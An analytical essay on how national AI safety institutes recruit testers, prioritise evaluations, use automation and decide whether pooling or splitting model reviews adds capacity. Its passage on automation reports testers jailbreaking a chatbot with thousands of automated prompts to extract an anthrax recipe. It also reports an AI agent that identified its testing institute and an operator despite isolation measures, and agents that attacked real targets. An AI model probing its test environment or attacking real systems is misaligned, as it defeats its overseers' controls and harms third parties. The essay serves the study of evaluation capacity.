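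They also recruit in some of the same places. UK AISI opened an office in San Francisco in 2024 to be closer to AI researchers, and the American centre has one there too. Xander Davies, who leads a British team that attacks models' safeguards, is an American who studied at Harvard. The American centre employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, while the British institute can hire Americans, so Britain can recruit testers from the US more easily than the reverse.

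An institute can hire from abroad without taking a tester from another institute. The New York Times describes Davies' alternative to moving to London as a technology job in San Francisco, not a post at the American centre. His move probably gave the institutes as a group one more tester, although a company lost a possible safety researcher.

The number of people willing to do this work can grow. In May 2024, UK AISI reported that its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers, and it has since more than tripled. Britain offered these researchers a salary, a large computing budget and early access to models. An institute without early access may find it harder to recruit, even with the same money.

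The American centre has had trouble keeping its staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. At the end of September, NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. By November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

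NIST has also lost more than 700 posts since President Trump returned to office, and its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289, according to CyberScoop. The centre is separate from that laboratory but works with other NIST teams on standards, so it probably has fewer colleagues to ask for help.

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to decisions about AI because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

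If the move goes ahead, the government will keep these people's expertise, and ministers need advice from people who understand the tests. But the three may have less time to run or supervise tests. They would be roughly a tenth of the staff if the centre has about 30. Britain makes similar demands on Jade Leung, one of its most senior experts, who is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In 2025 she also travelled to Australia to meet government leaders there.

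### People the leading institutes could not hire

Other countries can recruit people who would never work in London or Washington. Some don't want to emigrate. Others do secret work for their own government and could not easily do it for a foreign one. Skill in language testing also often depends on living in the country, as the Network's exercises in Kiswahili and Japanese suggested.

France's INESIA is the best example of an institute that began with existing experts. When it opened in January 2025, it brought together four state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE. LNE had specialised in AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems, according to LNE (2025). The leading institutes would have found it hard to recruit such people one by one.

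LNE's staff already know how to design a fair comparison and report its uncertainty, but they may need training in elicitation or in reading agents' records, because most of LNE's evaluations took place before today's AI agents existed. A cybersecurity agency's experts need less training in attack methods, but testing models takes them away from protecting government networks.

New members therefore increase the supply of testers most in language and culture, where they can recruit people with no background in AI and train them to label answers. They can also add statisticians and engineers, but more slowly. In cyber offence and biology, a new institute may only move experts from other parts of its own government. That could still be worthwhile, because those experts would be new to the Network and could spot risks that the British and American teams had missed.

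Institutes can also use outside experts. The American centre has invited them to work with it as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. UK AISI offers more than £15 million in research grants and has paid outsiders for new tests. These arrangements work best for tasks and methods that the institutes can publish, and are less useful when a developer lets only a few named staff see an unreleased model.

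### What to test first

INESIA's *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, published in July 2026, covers shortages of time, computing, access and expertise, according to UK AISI's summary. The paper recommends that evaluators first identify the decision a test should inform and the results that would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests, look for signs that a more thorough one is worthwhile, and state the limits of their work in every report.

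Suppose an institute has 10 new models to check and a thorough cyber review takes four weeks of an expert's time (an invented figure). Reviewing them all would take 40 weeks. If the institute first gives each model a two-day light test and only three show signs of danger, the light tests take four weeks and the full reviews take 12, for a total of 16. The institute might save even more time by checking beforehand whether the result would affect any decision, because it could drop the test if it wouldn't.

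A light test may miss something dangerous, especially with a small token budget. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If one of the seven models that passed the light test was dangerous, the institute would have saved its experts' time but failed to catch it. An institute could reduce this risk by running light tests with few tasks but a large token budget for each, which requires more computing but little extra staff time. It could also thoroughly review one or two of the models that passed.

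### How much can automated testing help?

UK AISI has already automated much of the repetitive work. When The New York Times visited, four of the institute's experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their first requests, so they used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for generating jailbreaks that work even against the best-defended systems. People still chose the target and the method.

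Automation can also reduce the time spent running tests and reading the results. The open-source tool optstop ends a test once its estimate is precise enough, which mainly saves computing. Transect, which UK AISI released in October, is more useful when experts are scarce, because it helps them follow an agent's long attempt at a task and decide which parts to read closely.

Using software to choose which records an expert reads could save a lot of time. A full run of UK AISI's cyber tasks can produce 535 records. If an expert needed half an hour for each, reading them all would take about 268 hours, or seven working weeks. If software picked out the tenth that most needed checking, reading those would take less than four working days. The half-hour and the tenth are invented figures. The expert would also have to read a random sample of the other records to check what the software was missing.

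IFP argues that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so staff who build them can later move to other work. That seems too optimistic for cyber tests, which have become too easy within about two years. It may be more accurate for the software that runs the tests. UK AISI published parts of its testing software in June 2026, so a smaller institute can start from those instead of hiring engineers to write everything from scratch.

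Some judgements still need an expert. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A program can flag a suspicious answer, but it may take a hacker to tell a real attack from a trick that works only in the test. A biologist has to judge whether a missing step in a recipe would stop an amateur. Checking automated scorers with statistics also requires answers that qualified people have marked.

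More automated testing also creates work for staff. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this. After the July incident in which agents attacked real targets, staff investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved as it did and published their findings in October. An institute that runs ten times as many tests with the same staff therefore needs to keep some engineers and model-behaviour specialists free for such problems.

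## Does dividing reviews among countries add capacity?

Dividing reviews adds capacity only if it frees people whose skills are in short supply. A simple formula makes this clearer. If several institutes put all their staff time into one pool, the number of reviews they can complete in a year is

pooled reviews = the smallest, over skills s, of (total hours in s) / (hours of s per review × (1 + c))

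The coordination overhead, c, is the extra staff time each review takes because several institutes share it. If sharing makes a review take 25% more staff time, c is 25%. The scarce skill is the one that gives the smallest number, and more hours in any other skill add no reviews.

### An invented example

Suppose a review takes 1,000 hours of engineering and 400 hours from specialists, such as cyber or biology experts. Three institutes have the following hours available each year (all figures are invented).

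| Institute | Engineering hours | Specialist hours | Reviews it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 3,200 | 8 |
| B | 6,000 | 1,600 | 4 |
| C | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 4,800 | |

If they work separately, A reviews eight models and B reviews four. Both governments worry most about the same leading models, so B's four are all among A's eight. C reviews none, so together they cover eight models.

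If the institutes pool their staff and lose no time to coordination, they have enough engineers for 20 reviews but enough specialists for only 12, so they can review 12 models.

| Arrangement | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Apart | 8 |
| Pooled, no coordination cost | 12 |
| The same without C | 12 |
| Pooled, c = 25% | 9 |
| Pooled, c = 50% | 8 |
| Pooled, no coordination cost, C has 800 specialist hours | 14 |

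C supplies a fifth of the engineering hours but doesn't increase the number of reviews, because the partners have only enough specialists for 12. C's engineers would add capacity only if there were enough specialists for more than 16. Shared software doesn't remove this limit either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, but even if it halved the engineering time, the specialists could still complete only 12 reviews.

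C could help by hiring specialists, or its engineers could build tools that save specialists' time. Suppose they spend all 4,000 hours on software that picks out the records an expert most needs to read, and this cuts the specialist time per review from 400 hours to 300. The specialists could then do 16 reviews instead of 12. A and B have just enough engineers for 16, so C would have added four reviews without having any biologists.

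If coordination makes each review take 50% longer for both engineers and specialists, pooling no longer adds capacity. If only the engineers took 50% longer, the partners could still do 12 reviews, because they have engineering hours to spare. Institutes should therefore keep their specialists out of as many coordination meetings as they can.

The institutes cover four more models only because B no longer repeats A's work. They could get the same gain without sharing any staff, just by agreeing on who reviews which model. They would still have to read each other's reports. If that took 20 specialist hours per review, the coordination cost c would be 5% and they would cover 11 models in total. The gain would also be smaller if B had repeated less of A's work. If B had repeated only two of A's reviews, the institutes would have covered 10 models working separately, and a coordination cost of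 20% would have cancelled the gain.

### What a second review is worth

Another drawback of pooling is that no model gets a second review. Suppose that each of 12 models contains one serious flaw and that a review has a 30% chance of missing it (also invented). If pooling adds no overhead, every model gets one review, and the reviews find 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 flaws on average.

When the institutes work separately, A finds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 flaws in the four models that only it reviews. In the four that B also reviews, both institutes miss a flaw with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if their misses are independent, so together they find 4 × 0.91 = 3.64 flaws, for a total of 6.44. They find more flaws overall when they pool reviews, but only 2.8 rather than 3.64 in the four models that would otherwise have had two reviews.

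But two reviewers often miss the same flaws. If m is the chance that a reviewer misses a flaw and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the chance that both miss it is m² + r × m × (1 − m). With m = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this is 0.195, compared with 0.09 if their misses were uncorrelated, and reviewers working separately find 6.02 flaws.

| Arrangement | Models covered | Flaws found, of 12 |
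|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no coordination cost | 12 | 8.4 |
| Pooled, c = 25% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Apart, independent misses | 8 | 6.44 |
| Apart, misses correlated at 0.5 | 8 | 6.02 |

If coordination takes up 25% of the partners' capacity, pooling covers one more model than separate work but finds slightly fewer flaws, assuming the partners' misses are independent. To find more flaws than they would separately, they would have to keep coordination to 20% of capacity or less, far below the 50% limit based on the number of reviews alone. If their misses are correlated at 0.5, the limit rises from 20% to a third.

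These totals count every flaw as equally serious. A first review of a model finds 0.7 flaws on average, while a second review adds 0.21, or about 0.1 if the two reviews' misses have a correlation of 0.5. A second review of one model is therefore a better use of time than a first review of another only if a missed flaw would do at least 3.3 times as much harm in the model already reviewed, or 6.7 times with the correlation.

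A few leading models may well pass that test. Suppose two of the 12 models matter five times as much as the others, and weight each flaw accordingly. If reviewers miss flaws independently, reviewing each model once scores 14.0, while reviewing the two leading models twice and skipping two minor ones scores 14.7. Partners should probably divide up the ordinary models but both test the most important ones, as long as they don't tend to miss the same flaws.

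### Do reviewers miss the same things?

There seem to be no figures on how often AI institutes miss the same flaws. Researchers in other fields have measured how much a second reviewer adds, and the results vary widely.

In breast cancer screening, a second reader adds little. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that eight radiologists, reading alone, found 63.9% of cancers on average. If their misses had been independent, two readers would have found about 87%. With a second reader and a discussion of disagreements, the figure rose only to 68.6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the two readers' misses. This may be partly because some cancers were not visible on the image, so no reader could have found them. The choice of second reader also mattered. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers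 that only a second reader caught.

Second readers also raise more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's verdict. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second another 82, but the second also called back 612 more women, most of whom did not have cancer. In AI testing, a false alarm could delay a release and take up specialists' time.

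Researchers who screen published studies gain much more from a second reader than radiologists do. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a trial in which one person reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies and two people missed 3%. If their misses had been independent, two people would have missed about 2%, so the correlation was close to zero. People probably miss abstracts because their attention slips more or less at random, whereas radiologists tend to miss the cancers that are hard for anyone to see.

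An average can also hide bad cases. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites earlier research in which single readers missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. In another analysis it cites, using a single reader substantially changed the conclusions of three of six reviews.

Software testing is closer to the institutes' work. Multi-version programming is meant to guard against mistakes by running, for example, three versions of a program and taking the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million inputs.

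Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that one version failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a group of three failed on 4 in 100,000. The group did about 17 times better than a single version, but it would have done nearly 500 times better if the versions had failed independently. Critics blamed careless student programming. Knight and Leveson replied that six of the 27 versions had never failed, and that a NASA-led group had found the same pattern in 20 other programs. Versions often failed on the same inputs even though their programmers had made different mistakes, because some inputs were hard to handle correctly. Knight and Leveson also suspected that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

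AI institutes make both kinds of error. A tester who skims a long record may miss something that a colleague would notice, and a second review helps a lot with such slips. But if a dangerous ability appears only with a very large token budget, every institute that tests with a small one will miss it.

A faulty shared task can mislead every institute in the same way. Seah and colleagues describe one hacking task from the Network's July 2025 exercise that both models failed in all ten attempts. The test environment could not download a file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser. Institutes running this task in the same environment would have blamed the model, and comparing their scores would not have exposed the mistake.

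Using a different method can be as useful as involving a different institute. In the same exercise, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in fewer than half of the failed attempts at the easier hacking tasks. A language model that scanned the same records found missing, damaged or wrongly formatted files in about half of all attempts. The two methods counted somewhat different things, but anyone who used only the keyword search would probably have underestimated how common technical faults were.

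The second reviewer should also not see the first verdict before finishing. After complaints about the previous exercise, Singapore put the automated scorers' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human reviewers. Institutes that review the same model could similarly wait to exchange scores until both have finished.

### The case that pooling adds capacity

The optimistic argument has four premises:

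1. Institutes repeat one another's work.
2. Each government will accept a partner's results.
3. Partners have people with the scarce skills.
4. Coordination costs little.

It isn't clear how much work the institutes repeat. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested the same two models in mostly the same subjects, though with different tasks. Their public reports have overlapped less since then, with UK AISI writing mainly about leading American models and the American centre mainly about Chinese ones. They may still repeat a lot of unpublished work, since both have agreements with several of the same developers.

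Repeated testing burdens developers too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways or go through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Pooling tests could therefore save developers time even where it saves the institutes little.

The weakest premise is that governments will accept a partner's results. No member has promised to do so, and UK AISI planned further tests of its own even after the joint Kimi K3 assessment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and left the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The US missed the July 2025 exercise, but it hosted the members that December and tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026, three months after the paper appeared.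 Still, joint work doesn't save a review unless one partner then skips work it would otherwise have done, and there is no public example of that.

Whether partners have the scarce skills depends on the subject. They clearly have them in languages. In hacking tests, France, Australia and the EU have enough experience to take on some of the work. In biology and chemistry, only the British and American institutes have a public record, so all ten members together might complete no more biology reviews than those two alone.

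Sometimes the scarce resource is computing power rather than skill. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no publicly documented computing of its own. If that is all Kenya lacks, a partner could supply it cheaply. But equipment alone may not be enough. The researchers also describe a Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals supplied the scans but did none of the analysis, even though the study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so computing power can't have been the main barrier to their doing it.

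No institute has published the hours it spent on coordination, but the July 2025 exercise gives some idea of the work involved. The British, Australian and European testers first ran the same 119 hacking tasks to check that their set-ups matched. If each institute ran the full set ten times on both models, it made 2,380 attempts, and two-thirds of the three institutes' combined attempts were repetition. Most of the cost of that repetition was computing, which is cheap. Six institutes then divided up the analysis of nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up or repeating the same step.

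Agreeing on what counts as a failure took people more time. In the fraud and data-leak tests, for example, reviewers had to decide whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before a test begins.

Research on literature screening allows a rough estimate of c. Screening by one reader takes about 60% less working time than screening by two. If one reader takes 40 hours, two take 100 in total, which is 20 more than twice the work of one. They probably spend most of those 20 hours settling disagreements, so coordination adds roughly 25% to the working time. At that level, pooling in the example finds slightly fewer flaws than separate work with independent misses. Testing an AI agent is more complicated than reading abstracts, and institutes work in different time zones under different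 secrecy rules, so c could easily be higher for them. It would probably fall as they got used to working together.

### The case that pooling spreads experts thin

Sceptics can start from the same formula:

1. A few specialists limit the number of reviews.
2. Most of them work at one or two institutes.
3. New partners need those specialists' help.
4. The help takes more of the specialists' time than the partners give back.

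Suppose C's staff need 400 hours a year from A's specialists, who train them and check their work. C's membership then reduces the pool from 4,800 specialist hours to 4,400, and the partners complete 11 reviews instead of 12, even though C's name appears on the reports.

Before the Network first met, CSIS similarly warned that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money, and that new members without enough expertise could add to the burden on everyone. It suggested that the Network might set a minimum level of expertise for joining. It also noted that the G7, the UN, the OECD and other bodies all draw on the same small group of officials who know about AI. More recently, Cavanaugh and Camilleri urged UK AISI not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset.

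Thurnherr draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of capacity at the British and American institutes. She argues that they should share research plans and early results so that other institutes don't repeat old work and can reach the forefront of research sooner. She concedes that choosing and preparing material to share also takes time.

The sceptics' premises hold best for biology. There are few specialists, at least on the public record, and a new partner would need a lot of their help before it could test anything secret. The premises are weaker for hacking tests, because several members can already run them. They hardly apply to languages, where the partners know things that the leading institutes don't.

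The argument also depends on the number of specialists staying fixed, which is reasonable to assume for a review due next month but not over several years. If the 400 hours of help let C build a specialist team that could provide 800 hours a year without further help, the partners would lose one review in the first year and gain two in every later year, for a net gain of one by the end of the second year.

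More institutes ran models in each successive Network exercise, but none of the newer ones is known to have taken over a review that Britain or America then dropped. Until that happens, the two countries spend time training partners without getting any of it back.

### Should each institute specialise?

Two articles on the OECD's AI policy website propose specialisation as a way round the shortage. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries might divide the work by region or by subject. *Safer together* favours division by subject and predicts that specialisation would reduce competition for scarce staff, because institutes would not all need the same experts. A small institute might be able to maintain a good team in one subject, such as cyber, biology or model behaviour, but it can't do so in all of them.

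The Network's members have already divided work on a small scale, splitting translation and labelling by language and the July 2025 tests by subject. Dividing by language is easier because the speakers already live in different countries, whereas dividing by subject requires a government to decide not to build its own full team in a field such as biology.

Research is easier to divide than reviews. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that one institute could study how models work internally while another studies whether they make people more capable in biology. If one project runs late, the other can usually continue. Britain and Canada have a similar partnership, which the Cabinet Office says combines Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing. This makes good use of both, but Canadian staff will get little practice in running tests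 unless the staff exchanges that the two governments are "exploring" go ahead.

A review that two institutes divide by subject depends on both of them. Suppose institute A tests every model for cyber risk and institute B tests every model for biological risk. If A stops, no model gets a complete review. If they had divided the work by model instead, B could still complete its four full reviews a year.

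A political dispute could have the same effect. The American hold on models for Britain lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is more than half of the month that the voluntary American reviews can take. A partner can also stop testing without a dispute. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for several weeks in 2026 for security reasons, and if the other members had left all hacking tests to Britain, none of them could have taken over quickly.

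Specialisation can also fix roles too early. In 2024 CSIS thought it was premature to assign responsibilities. It suggested, however, that the American, British and Singaporean institutes could take on more for the time being, while others, such as Kenya and Australia, made more specialised contributions. Within a year Australia had run models in two exercises. A permanent division in 2024 might have kept Australia in a supporting role and left the Network with fewer people able to run hacking tests.

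Some work is too sensitive to share, and Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the British and EU bodies keep it separate. Specialisation would save the most in biology, where experts are scarcest, but it is also hardest to arrange there because the work will often be too sensitive to share.

A safer design would give every subject a lead institute and a deputy. The deputy could begin by running tests that the lead had designed. The EU's AI Office did this in July 2025, and Adan and colleagues call it "execution without design". Running the lead's tests would keep the deputy in practice and show whether the lead's instructions were clear enough to follow. Later the deputy should add tasks of its own, because if it only ran the lead's tests, it would repeat the lead's mistakes.

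If the partners in the invented example used two of their 12 reviews to repeat a colleague's work, they would cover 10 models and find about 7.4 flaws, assuming each reviewer's misses were independent of the other's. That is one fewer than if they repeated nothing, but one more than if they worked apart. A second institute would also know how to do the work if the lead had to stop. The deputy would need its own access to the models and at least a few specialists in the subject. For biology, only Britain and the United States currently meet both conditions.
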